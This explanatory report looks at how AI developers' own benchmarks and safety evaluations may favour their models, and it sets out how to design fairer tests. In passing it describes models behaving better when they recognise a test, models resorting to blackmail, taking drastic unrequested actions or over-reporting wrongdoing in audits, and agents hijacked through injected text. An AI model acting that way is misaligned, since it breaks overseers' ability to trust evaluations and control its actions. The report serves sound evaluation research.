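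Neither study reproduces the situation of a company building a benchmark, whose staff can try draft questions on their own system and keep the ones it does well on. In the studies, the models wrote questions from a fixed prompt.

Grading a model against answers it supplied adds another risk. A model may write a question based on an error, record the wrong answer as correct, and later get credit for repeating it. *SemVerBench* avoids this by ignoring the proposers' answers, but *BenchBench* uses them after filtering out suspect items. Two people checked 146 of the *BenchBench* questions, and at least one of them found a fatal flaw in five (3.4%). Wrong keys could therefore add a few points to a model's score on its own questions, about as much as the largest advantage in the study.

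## What happens when developers test the safety of their own models

A developer gains from a high score on most benchmarks, but not on every safety test. A high score for good behaviour, such as honesty with users, reassures customers and regulators. But a high score for a dangerous capability, such as writing software that attacks a network, may force the developer to add expensive safeguards or delay a release. The home advantage, h, can therefore be negative on a test of dangerous capabilities, meaning that the developer's test makes its model look less able than it is.

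A developer can get a low score without being dishonest. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task on 5% of attempts, a developer who tries ten times has a 60% chance of seeing no success, while one who tries 100 times has less than a 1% chance. A poor prompt can also hide an ability. CAISI, a US government centre, tested a Chinese model on three mathematics benchmarks for its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), and the model scored 5–10% lower without a prompt that its developer, Z.ai, had supplied. People who build ordinary benchmarks tend to under-tune their rivals' systems, but a developer testing for dangerous capabilities has the least reason to tune its own.

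These incentives don't determine what a developer will do. Skill at finding security flaws also helps sell models, so a developer has a reason to publicize it. Developers sometimes publish bad news too. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic disclosed that its filters against bioweapons requests had been off during 133 million exchanges with contractors, and that it downgraded its verdict from six months earlier.

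A developer can test its model thoroughly and still give false reassurance. The scenarios may be so easy that even a badly behaved model passes. The scoring may also follow the developer's own policy on how a model should behave, which only its own model has learned.

### Anthropic's behaviour audit

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a free tool for testing how models behave. A researcher describes a scenario in ordinary language. An "auditor" model plays the user and simulates any tools, while the model under test responds over many turns. A "judge" model then scores the conversation for behaviour such as deception or sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them too readily).

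In a pilot with 111 scenarios and 14 models, Anthropic found that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall score for misaligned behaviour, slightly below GPT-5's. Both scored about 0.15, compared with 0.42 to 0.44 for the four worst models. This narrow win is weak evidence that developers' own models do better on their tests, because five of the 13 models in the published chart were Anthropic's, and one of them would come first 38% of the time if the order were random. Another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 3, was one of the two worst for sycophancy and for encouraging users' delusions.

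Anthropic's models also did badly in an experiment on whistleblowing. The researchers gave seven models routine office work and hid evidence of wrongdoing among the documents. Claude Opus 4.1 tried to report the wrongdoing most often, with a score of about 0.8, and GPT-5 least often, with about 0.25. Anthropic regards such reports as generally inappropriate for current AI systems, partly because the models often misread what they see. For example, some models tried to report a company for putting sugar in candy. By Anthropic's standard, its own model did worst. A developer that wanted its models to report wrongdoing could use the same conversations to reverse the ranking.

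Models that detect a test can also distort safety comparisons, because they may behave better than usual. Suppose two models each misbehave in 2% of the scenarios they recognise as tests and 10% of the rest. If the first recognises half the scenarios as tests and the second recognises a tenth, their measured rates are 6% and 9.2%. The first looks about a third safer, although the two behave identically in real use. Anthropic warned that Sonnet 4.5's tendency to speculate about being tested complicates comparisons with it.

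Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes an attempt to make the scenarios more realistic. Rewriting the scenarios and filtering out implausible behaviour by the auditor cut the rate at which Claude models said they were in a test by a median of 47.3%. But the changes also made some opportunities to misbehave harder to notice. Some models missed them, and a model that misses an opportunity gets the same good score as one that notices it and declines.

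Anthropic then ran a larger comparison with 181 scenarios. Each model went through every scenario twice, once with a Claude auditor and once with a GPT auditor. Judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored each conversation, which limits the effect of any judge that prefers its own company's output. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 roughly tied for best overall. OpenAI's models were the least likely to take drastic actions nobody had asked for.

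This near tie doesn't show that Anthropic's tests are free of bias. Recent Claude models still mentioned being tested much more often than Gemini 3 Pro did, which may have made them look safer than they are. The choice of scenarios could also have helped or hurt them. Anthropic advises scenario writers to try drafts on several models, including older ones such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehaves more readily. The scenarios they keep may therefore reflect that model's weaknesses, which newer Claude models may share or Anthropic may already have fixed.

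Low scores don't show that a model is safe either. Anthropic says the absolute values are largely arbitrary, because they depend on how many scenarios could provoke a given behaviour. If 20 of 100 scenarios tempt a model to lie and it lies in half of those, its rate is 10%. Adding 100 scenarios that don't tempt it to lie cuts the rate to 5%, even though the model is no more honest.

Developers can also train a model to do well on a known safety test. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports that Claude, working on its own, trained models to score better on public benchmarks for all ten kinds of bad behaviour it tackled, without degrading the models' capabilities. Such gains may be real improvements, but once a model has been trained to do well on a benchmark, a high score is weaker evidence of how it behaves in situations the benchmark leaves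 out. For example, Anthropic has reported substantial progress on its earlier tests of whether models resort to blackmail, but its researchers later found other concerning behaviour by exploring new simulated workplaces.

Anthropic has used Petri in assessing every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It has since handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people will see Petri's results as neutral.

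### A test of political even-handedness

AI companies also have commercial reasons to look politically neutral. Fortune (2025) describes pressure from the Trump administration's new government purchasing rules and from public complaints about bias. Amid this pressure, Anthropic published a test on which its own models came third and fourth out of six.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test made up of 1,350 pairs of prompts. Each pair covers one contested topic from two opposing sides, such as a request to argue for Democratic healthcare policy and another to argue for Republican policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, and a model did well if it gave both sides answers of similar depth, helpfulness and strength of evidence.

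| Model | Even-handedness | System prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | None |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Its own |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Its own |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Its own |
| GPT-5 | 89% | None |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Its own |

Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation, had recently been changed to call for even-handedness, and Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably change the results. GPT-5 had no system prompt, which may partly explain its lower score, although Gemini had none either and came first.

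Anthropic's definition of even-handedness could also have helped Claude, because the company has trained its models since early 2024 on related traits, such as discussing politics objectively and avoiding strong partisan positions. Even with any advantage from the training and the grader, Claude ranked below Gemini and Grok. It might have ranked lower without them, but the published scores can't show this. Anthropic considers the differences among the top four too small to matter.

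Claude did better on a secondary measure, the share of answers that acknowledge opposing views. Opus 4.1 led with 46%, followed by Sonnet 4.5 with 35%, Grok 4 with 34% and Llama 4 with 31%. Anthropic first published 28% for Sonnet, below Grok and Llama, and corrected it 11 days later to 35%, just above them. The correction may be right, but developers tend to look less hard for errors that lower a rival's score than for errors that lower their own.

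Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which GPT-5 replaced Claude as the grader for a sample of 250 prompts. The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one was polite but didn't do what the user had asked, while Claude marked such pairs down. Claude's stricter reading seems closer to the stated aim, but the disagreement shows that Llama's very low score depends partly on how the grader interprets the criteria.

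Promptfoo's *Evaluating political bias in LLMs* measured four models' political positions on a seven-point scale and placed them all left of centre, with Claude Opus 4 and Grok closest to neutral. Claude ranked ahead of Gemini on this outside test but behind it on Anthropic's, the opposite of what we would expect if developers' tests favoured their own models. The comparison is rough because the tests used different Claude models and measured different things. A model with moderate opinions may still argue one side's case better than the other's.

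### When OpenAI and Anthropic swapped tests

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's publicly available models and published the results. Each company relaxed some of the outer safeguards on its own models, so the models did not always behave as they would have for ordinary users. Anthropic used automated auditing agents like those in Petri.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models overall. Anthropic was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were more willing than Claude to help simulated users with dangerous requests, including some about drugs and biological weapons. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card, its usual safety report, so Anthropic's tests of that model provided missing results rather than correcting a published score.

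Claude had mixed results in OpenAI's tests. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were good at obeying a system prompt when a user tried to override it, and slightly better than o3 in some of these conflicts. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's rules. On questions meant to provoke invented facts, Claude declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models declined less often and made more mistakes. Which behavior is safer depends on whether a missing answer or a wrong one does more harm, and developers can reasonably disagree about that.

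The exchange resembles the crossed experiment by Nießl and colleagues, but it doesn't yield an estimate of h because the companies tested different behaviours on different scales, and neither set of tests produced an overall winner. Each company also knew that the other would publish results about its models, which may have encouraged both to be fair, or to be gentle. One exchange between two companies is too little evidence to tell. The exchange is better evidence that another laboratory's tests uncover different problems.

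### Safety classifiers at home and away

A safety classifier is a program that decides whether a request or an answer is harmful, so that a chatbot can block it. Its makers first have to define harm. One company may count all instructions for picking locks as harmful, while another counts them only if the user mentions a burglary. If the makers label their test data by the definition they used in training, their classifier has an advantage over rivals trained on a different one.

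Meta's first comparison of its classifier, Llama Guard, with OpenAI's moderation service shows this. The scores below, where 1 is perfect, combine how many harmful requests a classifier catches with how few harmless ones it flags, across all levels of strictness.

| Test data | Llama Guard | OpenAI's service | Llama Guard's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's | 0.945 | 0.764 | +0.181 |
| OpenAI's | 0.847 | 0.856 | −0.009 |
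| ToxicChat, from university researchers | 0.626 | 0.588 | +0.038 |

Each company's classifier came first on its own company's data. If both had the same home advantage, the equations for two systems and two home tests give 0.095 for that advantage and 0.086 for Llama Guard's underlying lead. About half of Llama Guard's lead on Meta's data would then be home advantage. Llama Guard also led on ToxicChat, which comes from neither company, but by less. Meta ran all these tests, and a difference of 0.01 may not mean the same on each data set.

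WildGuard, from the research institute Ai2, had a more specific advantage on its developer's test, because Ai2 had trained it to recognise disguised requests, such as a harmful question wrapped in a story. It scored 88.9 out of 100 on that test, against 70.9 for Meta's Llama Guard 2. On OpenAI's data, Llama Guard 2 led by 76.1 to 72.1. Ai2's test mixes plain and disguised requests, and WildGuard led by 6 points on the plain ones and 39 on the disguised ones. The lead on disguised requests reflects a useful skill that other test data measured less. Ai2's test is therefore more relevant to a company whose chatbot faces determined attackers than to a company whose users rarely try to hide what they want.

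Google's ShieldGemma and Ai2's WildGuard also each beat the other on their own developer's data. Google reported that the medium-sized ShieldGemma scored 82.8 on Google's data, compared with 77.9 for WildGuard. On Ai2's data, WildGuard scored about 89 and the same ShieldGemma about 58, according to tests by GuardReasoner's developers, who had their own later classifier to promote but no obvious stake in which of the other two scored higher. In the same tests, results were split on two datasets that neither Google nor Ai2 made, with ShieldGemma ahead by about 6 points on OpenAI's data and WildGuard ahead by about 3 on ToxicChat.

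These results come closest, of all the safety evidence, to measuring a home advantage, because the same classifiers were run on both companies' tests. But they cover too few classifiers and data sets to estimate the advantage's typical size. They also can't separate a classifier's skill from its agreement with a definition. As with HealthBench's rubric, doing so would require several outside groups to judge the same material by their own standards.

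Published defences against misuse have generally performed much worse when other researchers attacked them than in their developers' own tests.

### What Z.ai left out

A developer can avoid an unfavourable safety score by publishing none. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it reported how well the model wrote software but gave no results for cyberattack skills, agent security or safeguards against misuse, all of which CAISI tested.

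GLM-5.2 did better on agent security than Z.ai's silence might suggest. An agent is hijacked when text in an email or document makes it obey an attacker instead of its user. From 31 publicly known attacks, CAISI chose the one that worked best on each model in practice scenarios, then used it in new scenarios. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. An automated system also developed attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 held out against these longer than other models with downloadable weights, but not as long as the leading American models.

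GLM-5.2's safeguards were less consistent. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused in ten tasks that required it to build a working attack on software. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones. The American models ran with their companies' extra filters, while GLM-5.2 ran without any, as it would on a user's own computer. The comparison therefore reflects what each product allows and can't show which model has learned to refuse more. Users of a model with downloadable weights can also remove its refusals altogether.

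None of this shows that Z.ai's models do better in its own safety tests than in outside ones, because Z.ai published no results of its own to compare. It did not run the tests, or at least did not publish the results, some of which it could have advertised. A buyer who took the lack of published results as proof of bad security would have been wrong about hijacking.

Z.ai did publish results on software, but CAISI's findings were less favourable. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks. On PortBench, CAISI's private software test, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%, a gap of about three standard errors. CAISI also rated GLM-5.2 significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on that test. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's scores on two science and mathematics benchmarks, so a faulty setup probably doesn't explain the difference. As with DeepSeek,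 the difference may come from training for familiar kinds of test, or from CAISI's choice of an unfamiliar one.

### Anthropic's estimate of its own acceleration

Some safety questions have no benchmark that settles them, so the developer has to weigh several kinds of evidence. One such question is how much AI speeds up AI research, which matters for safety because rapid acceleration could leave less time to notice and fix dangerous behaviour. Anthropic addresses this question in its risk reports, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed two of those reports.

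The first, from February 2026, concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines the evidence, which rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Even if all 16 people in a random sample say no, up to 17% of the whole staff could plausibly say yes. METR (2026) also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it.

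METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. The miscounted answer made the report slightly more reassuring than it should have been. Weak testing was the larger fault, though the conclusion still held.

The second report, from August 2026, stated that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR also read a private version. Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup in that version was just below two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a speedup above two plausible.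 METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate, but it was an understatement because it left out how close that estimate was to two and how uncertain it was. This matters because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed it by July, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

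Most of METR's team thought that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but Brinsa reports that a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. This estimate can't be used to check the August statement directly, because it covers a later date and includes every cause of faster progress, while the August statement concerned only help from AI. METR attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI, so if the pace doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the earlier pace.

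Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR worked from Anthropic's records and staff interviews, and didn't try the unreleased models itself. It could therefore notice that Anthropic's public wording was more reassuring than its private wording, but it could easily have missed an ability that Anthropic's own tests failed to reveal.

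Two reports from one company are too few to show whether developers usually understate such risks. Anthropic also let METR compare the private version with the public one, and companies that don't allow that comparison may leave out more.

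## How to design a safety evaluation when its author also has a system in it

A laboratory that tests its own model alongside its rivals' can prevent much of the home advantage by designing the test carefully, and it can measure some of what remains. In an example with invented numbers, a laboratory compares four chatbots on how often they refuse harmful requests. Model A is its own, and B, C and D belong to competitors. Four groups each write 100 requests: the laboratory's staff, a university, a charity and a security company.

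| Model | Refusals out of 400 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A (the laboratory's own) | 340 | 85.0% |
| C | 332 | 83.0% |
| B | 328 | 82.0% |
| D | 284 | 71.0% |

### Write down the claim and the decision it serves

"A is the safest model" is too vague to test. If a company that runs a homework chatbot for teenagers will use the results to choose a model, a suitable claim would be that A gives harmful answers to fewer single English requests from ordinary users than B, C or D does. Writing the claim down before the evaluation stops the laboratory from looking for whichever claim its results happen to support. The laboratory will have to make a more modest announcement. If it later advertises A as safe against expert attackers, anyone can check the written claim and see that the advertisement goes too far.

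NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government evaluators, advises testers to define exactly what they are measuring and to say what they leave out. The guidance mainly concerns tests of ability and doesn't cover refusal tests, but this advice applies to both.

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) is a real test much like the one in the example. The nonprofit MLCommons developed it through a working group that included staff from Google, Meta and other companies with their own models. Its requests imitate users who ask openly for something harmful and users who know simple tricks, such as posing as a safety researcher. Ghosh and colleagues warn that an expert attacker would get unsafe answers substantially more often, so AILuminate results can't support a claim that a system is safe against experts.

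The claim should also rule out easy ways to win. A program that refuses everything would score 100% and beat all four models, so the laboratory also needs to include harmless requests and limit how many of them a model may refuse. In the example, all four models stay within the limit.

### Fix the design before seeing any results

The plan should specify the requests, the model versions, the main measure and the analysis. Otherwise the laboratory could look at the results and then exclude, say, the charity's requests as unclear. A refused 80 of the charity's requests and B refused 85, so excluding them would widen A's lead over B from 3.0 points to 5.7. Honest researchers may make such exclusions too, as Boulesteix and colleagues warn.

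The plan must also set the number of requests in the test. Boulesteix and colleagues give an example in which researchers would need 43 data sets to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two methods. By a similar calculation, with 400 requests the laboratory would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points between two models that score around 85%. Detecting 3 points would take more than 2,000 requests, or somewhat fewer if the analysis compares the models request by request. The plan should therefore specify which leads count as ties. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) recommends declaring ties instead of ranking the tied systems, even if that leaves several winners.

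NAAIMES considers it best practice for evaluators to preregister, which means writing and approving their experiments, and even a draft of the report, before they start working with the model. *EnvOS* (2026), a system for testing agents that use computers, also recorded digital fingerprints of its files, and its software will not start a run if a file has changed since.

A team can commit to its design before the models exist. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) registered its data, 11 configurations and exclusion rules in March 2026, then tested six models released later. This gives less protection when a laboratory tests its own next model, because the laboratory can train that model with the registered test in mind.

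According to *Reproducibility* (2025), preregistration can make projects longer and more stressful, though researchers who have tried it generally recommend it. Publication venues for AI research don't require it. A plan doesn't have to be perfect, since a team can change it openly. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, for example, reports 147 logged amendments. An undated plan is more worrying, as is a measure that appears in the plan but not in the results. One item on the checklist by Reuel and colleagues is whether a public, timestamped plan existed before the developers finished building the test.

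### Give every model the same effort

Refusal rates depend on the system prompt and settings as well as the model. Suppose each developer's recommended system prompt raises its model's score by 6 points. If the laboratory used only its own recommended prompt, B would score 76% instead of 82%, and A's lead would be 9 points instead of 3.

Weber and colleagues describe three ways to choose settings:

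- Use the defaults, as an untrained user would.
- Use published values or past experience, as an expert would.
- Search systematically for the best values.

Each can be fair if the tester uses it for every system. The homework company needs results for the settings it would actually use. *Benchmarking in cluster analysis* adds that testers should give every method equal time for setup, debugging and tuning. The laboratory can show that it did so by publishing a log of hours and trials for each model.

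NAAIMES says evaluators should always mark every model's answers the same way, but may vary prompts and settings between models if the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best.

The laboratory could also invite each developer to configure its own model, and report who declined. This takes time and requires rivals to cooperate, and each result would depend on the team's skill as well as the model's quality. To separate the two, Boulesteix and colleagues suggest that experts also run the methods they know less well. With four teams and four models, that means 16 configurations instead of four.

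Whoever tunes a system needs a separate set of requests for tuning. As a starting point, NAAIMES suggests using a few items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and only 20–30% for the final test. Splitting the 400 requests this way would leave 80 to 120 for the final test and raise the standard error of A's score from 1.8 points to between 3.3 and 4.0. It would be better for the laboratory to collect extra requests for tuning.

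A rival system may score far below its developer's published result because it is poorly tuned or, as NAAIMES warns, because the company hosting it is serving a degraded version. The laboratory should investigate such a gap before running the full test.

### Take requests and rubrics from several parties

If the laboratory's staff wrote all the requests, most would cover harms the staff already knew about and had probably trained A to refuse. With four groups of authors, the staff write only a quarter of the test, and the laboratory can measure how much that quarter favours A.

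Finding outside authors takes work. MLCommons considered more than 25 candidates for AILuminate, invited six to submit full proposals and chose three. Each of the three supplied about a third of the requests, spread evenly over 12 kinds of harm. The suppliers had to record whether a language model had written or translated any part of a request. The laboratory in the example needs the same record, because requests that its staff wrote with A's help may favor A.

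Outside requests don't help much if the laboratory alone decides what counts as a good answer. In AILuminate, an answer to a request for medical, legal, financial or electoral advice passes if it is a refusal or includes a disclaimer, whether or not the advice is correct. A model trained to add disclaimers would do better under this rule than under one that required a refusal. The laboratory should therefore ask the outside groups for marking rules too, and mark the same answers under each group's rules. If A leads only under the laboratory's own rules, its lead depends on a disputed definition of harm.

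### Keep a held-out test

The outside groups should keep their 300 requests secret until the laboratory has fixed the version of A it will test, so that nobody can train A on them. AILuminate has 12,000 secret requests for official results and 12,000 for practice. MLCommons drew both sets at random from the same pool, so a system that hasn't trained on the practice requests should do about equally well on both. MLCommons also keeps some requests in reserve that it can rotate into the official test.

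Suppose the laboratory in the example had 300 practice requests from the same outside groups, and A refused 90% of those but only 81% of the secret ones. The 9-point drop would be about three times its standard error. If the other models showed no such drop, A's developers had probably trained it on the practice requests.

Keeping the requests secret prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes. Publishing a sample helps, and MLCommons releases 10% of its practice set. Secrecy is also hard to maintain because, although the laboratory can run A on its own computers, it may have to send the requests to competitors' servers to test B, C and D. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, suggest treating a test as leaked once it has been sent to such a server. By this rule, the laboratory would need new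 requests for every round.

Sculley and colleagues think competitions with hidden data should be the field's standard. In the strictest form, teams give their models to an organiser, who runs them all on a secure computer with no network connection. Some organisers also wait until after the deadline to collect the test data or the answers. In a competition to predict what proteins do, 1,625 teams submitted predictions before anyone had determined the answers in a laboratory. Another competition freezes the submitted models for three months, then tests them on software problems reported in the meantime. The laboratory in the example could similarly ask the outside groups to write their requests only after it has chosen the four model versions.

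All the authors work at Kaggle, a Google-owned company that runs competitions, or did this work there. The paper discloses the ownership, but its case rests mostly on examples from Kaggle's own competitions. It also cites evidence against its case. Image-recognition systems ranked much the same on new pictures as on a public benchmark that researchers had reused for years. Sculley and colleagues think leaks matter more for language models, which train on enormous amounts of data.

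Competitions can leak answers too. In one that Sculley and colleagues describe, contestants could work out the answers from the files' timestamps. Companies may also refuse to hand over their most valuable models. And even with hidden data, an organiser that entered its own model could still choose tasks that favour it.

NIST (2026) is building a permanent test service in which some participants supply secret data and others supply models. When it published its plans in July 2026, it had three tests and results for only one model.

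### Hide which model is which

Graders may score A more leniently if they know the laboratory made it, and analysts may look harder for a bug when A scores badly. To prevent this, Boulesteix and colleagues suggest giving the systems uninformative labels and hiding any error messages that would identify them. The team then decides which surprising results to investigate without knowing whose they are, and learns the names only at the end. Debugging takes longer because the hidden messages often contain the information needed to fix a problem.

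Removing the names isn't always enough. In the study by Ansari and colleagues, models favoured their own answers even without names, and human graders may recognise a model by how it phrases a refusal. The laboratory can check by asking graders to guess which of the four models wrote each answer. Random guesses would be right about 25% of the time, so if graders identify A's answers 60% of the time, the blinding has failed.

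Using several graders is another safeguard. AILuminate combines the verdicts of several language models because a single model might favour its developer's systems. MLCommons keeps the models' identities secret so that nobody can use those models to get a perfect score without making a system safe. NAAIMES also advises comparing model graders with human judgements on a representative sample.

Ghosh and colleagues think grader error is the largest source of uncertainty in AILuminate. Its graders rarely miss a harmful answer, but they often mark acceptable answers as harmful. AILuminate grades each system relative to a reference system, and Ghosh and colleagues argue that this largely cancels the error. As with HealthBench's grader, the error cancels only if the graders treat all systems alike. If A and B refused 85% and 82% of the requests, and the graders wrongly marked 2% of A's refusals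 but 5% of B's as harmful, A's lead would grow from 3 points to 5.4.

### Publish every run

Without a record of every run, the laboratory could repeat the test until A came first. NAAIMES recommends keeping full logs and labelling each run as debugging, development or final. Evaluators should also record the settings they tried and rejected. Storing and checking these records takes time, and the laboratory may have to remove harmful answers before publication. Missing run numbers, or more final runs for A than for its rivals, suggest that the laboratory left something out.

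The laboratory also needs a rule for runs that return an error message instead of an answer. Suppose 16 of B's 72 failures were error messages, perhaps because a filter blocked the request. Counting them as refusals would raise B's score from 82.0% to 86.0%, and excluding them would raise it to 85.4%. Either choice would put B ahead of A. In the rest of the example, all 72 failures are harmful answers.

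*EnvOS* set its rule for replacing runs in advance. It allowed a run to be replaced if the company hosting the model did not deliver what it had promised, but only twice for each condition. If a model used up its allowed actions without finishing, that counted as a failure.

When the code and data are public, rivals can correct a poor configuration or add a new model. *Building a continuous benchmarking ecosystem in bioinformatics* (Mallona, Soneson and colleagues, 2025) proposes shared systems that keep such comparisons up to date and record who contributed what. Somebody still has to pay for the computing and decide which contributions to accept.

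### How to report the laboratory's own model

If model A has to stay in the comparison, the laboratory should mark A's row as the benchmark author's own system and break down every model's published scores by who wrote the requests.

| Who wrote the requests | A (author's own) | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory (100) | 96% | 76% | 92% | 70% |
| University (100) | 82% | 84% | 80% | 71% |
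| Charity (100) | 80% | 85% | 79% | 73% |
| Security company (100) | 82% | 83% | 81% | 70% |
| All four groups (400) | 85.0% | 82.0% | 83.0% | 71.0% |
| Outside groups only (300) | 81.3% | 84.0% | 80.0% | 71.3% |

A's away result is 81.3%, which puts it second to B. Its own-item gap is 96 − 81.3, or 14.7 points, with a standard error of

√(0.96 × 0.04/100 + 0.813 × 0.187/300) = 0.030, or 3.0 points

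Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the gap. Easier requests also explain little of it, because the other three models scored only 0.9 points higher, on average, on the laboratory's requests than on the outside groups' requests. Subtracting this difference leaves 13.8 points, with a standard error of about 4.0 if the models' errors are independent. They probably aren't, because all four models answered the same requests. Statistical models like those NIST applied to benchmark results can account for this dependence, and ExecutiveGov reports that such models can measure uncertainty more precisely if the analyst specifies them correctly.

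The gap shows that the laboratory's requests favour A, but not why. The staff may have trained A on similar requests, or A may really be better at handling the harms they wrote about. Either way, a sceptical reader should rank the systems by their results on the outside groups' requests.

On those requests, the differences between A, B and C are all small enough to be due to chance, while D refuses significantly less often than the other three. The laboratory wanted to announce that its model was the safest, but these results don't support that claim. The homework company could reasonably choose among A, B and C on price, or on how rarely they refuse harmless questions.

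The laboratory should also publish a ranking without A, but leaving out A's row doesn't remove the bias from the other scores. C beats B by 1 point across all 400 requests, but B beats C by 4 on the outside groups' requests. C did 12 points better on the laboratory's requests than on the others, while B did 8 points worse. Perhaps C's developer trained it on A's answers, or shares the laboratory's view of what counts as harmful. A biased rubric or grader could also favour C. A ranking that leaves out the company's own products, as *IBIB* does, can therefore still favour competitors' systems that resemble them.

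Grades are less sensitive than ranks to such shifts. AILuminate divides a system's rate of harmful answers by that of a reference system. A ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 earns "Good", and one from 1.5 up to 3 earns "Fair". If B were the reference system, A, B and C would all be "Good" and D would be "Fair", with or without the laboratory's requests. But the bands are so wide that one "Good" system could give harmful answers almost three times as often as another.

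### What to change for dangerous-capability tests

When a test measures whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network, the equal-effort rule can give false reassurance. A weak model may stop improving after a small amount of computing, while a stronger one would keep solving more tasks if given more. Limiting both to the small amount follows the rule but hides what the stronger model can do.

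The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular found this problem in tests of hacking skill. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* concludes that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do. About 8% of the tasks needed more than 10 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. AISI also tested models on a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and none completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

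The laboratory should therefore keep raising each model's budget until the score stops improving or it can't afford to continue, and publish the score at each budget. Readers can still compare models at equal budgets, but the decision about whether a model is safe to release should depend on its highest score. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

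Letting developers configure their own models is also riskier here, because each may prefer a low score. Outsiders should do the tuning, with technical help from the developer. They should normally switch off the model's safeguards, since a refusal can look like a lack of ability. In the scores by item author, the warning sign is now that A does unusually badly, rather than unusually well, on tasks written by the laboratory's own staff.

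Publishing the tasks could help criminals, and full logs might contain working attacks. The laboratory can publish the settings, the number of runs and the scores grouped by who wrote each task, and show the tasks and logs only to vetted reviewers. If it publishes a digital fingerprint of the task file before testing, the reviewers can later confirm that the tasks haven't changed. Sending the tasks to competitors' servers gives the competitors a copy, so the laboratory needs an agreement on who may read and store them.

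## Who should run a safety evaluation and how independence is checked

Whoever runs even a carefully designed safety evaluation decides what to test, when to stop and what to announce. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but that there are many questions about the field's independence.

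*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) calls an evaluation independent if the evaluators can use their own judgement and report their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever provides the resources for the test. Evaluators also need the means to run and repeat their tests and to keep testing over time. A university team with no ties to any developer could still fall short if it relies on free computing credits that a cloud company can withdraw.

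### Five kinds of tester

| Tester | Access to the model | Who pays | Result it might prefer | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Complete, including unreleased versions | The developer | Its model looks safe | Whatever it chooses |
| A rival developer | The public model, or more by agreement | The rival | The model looks unsafe | Whatever any agreement allows |
| A paid outside evaluator | Whatever the contract grants | Usually the developer | One that brings more work | Whatever the contract allows |
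| A non-profit | Whatever the developer grants | Donors, sometimes including AI companies' staff | One that suits its donors or keeps its access | Often its conclusions, but not all the evidence |
| A government institute | The public model, or more by agreement | Taxpayers | One that suits national policy | Its findings, though it may keep the tests secret |

A rival company has the skill to test a model thoroughly and no reason to hide its faults, but it gains if the model looks bad. If the two companies are testing each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, each may instead be lenient.

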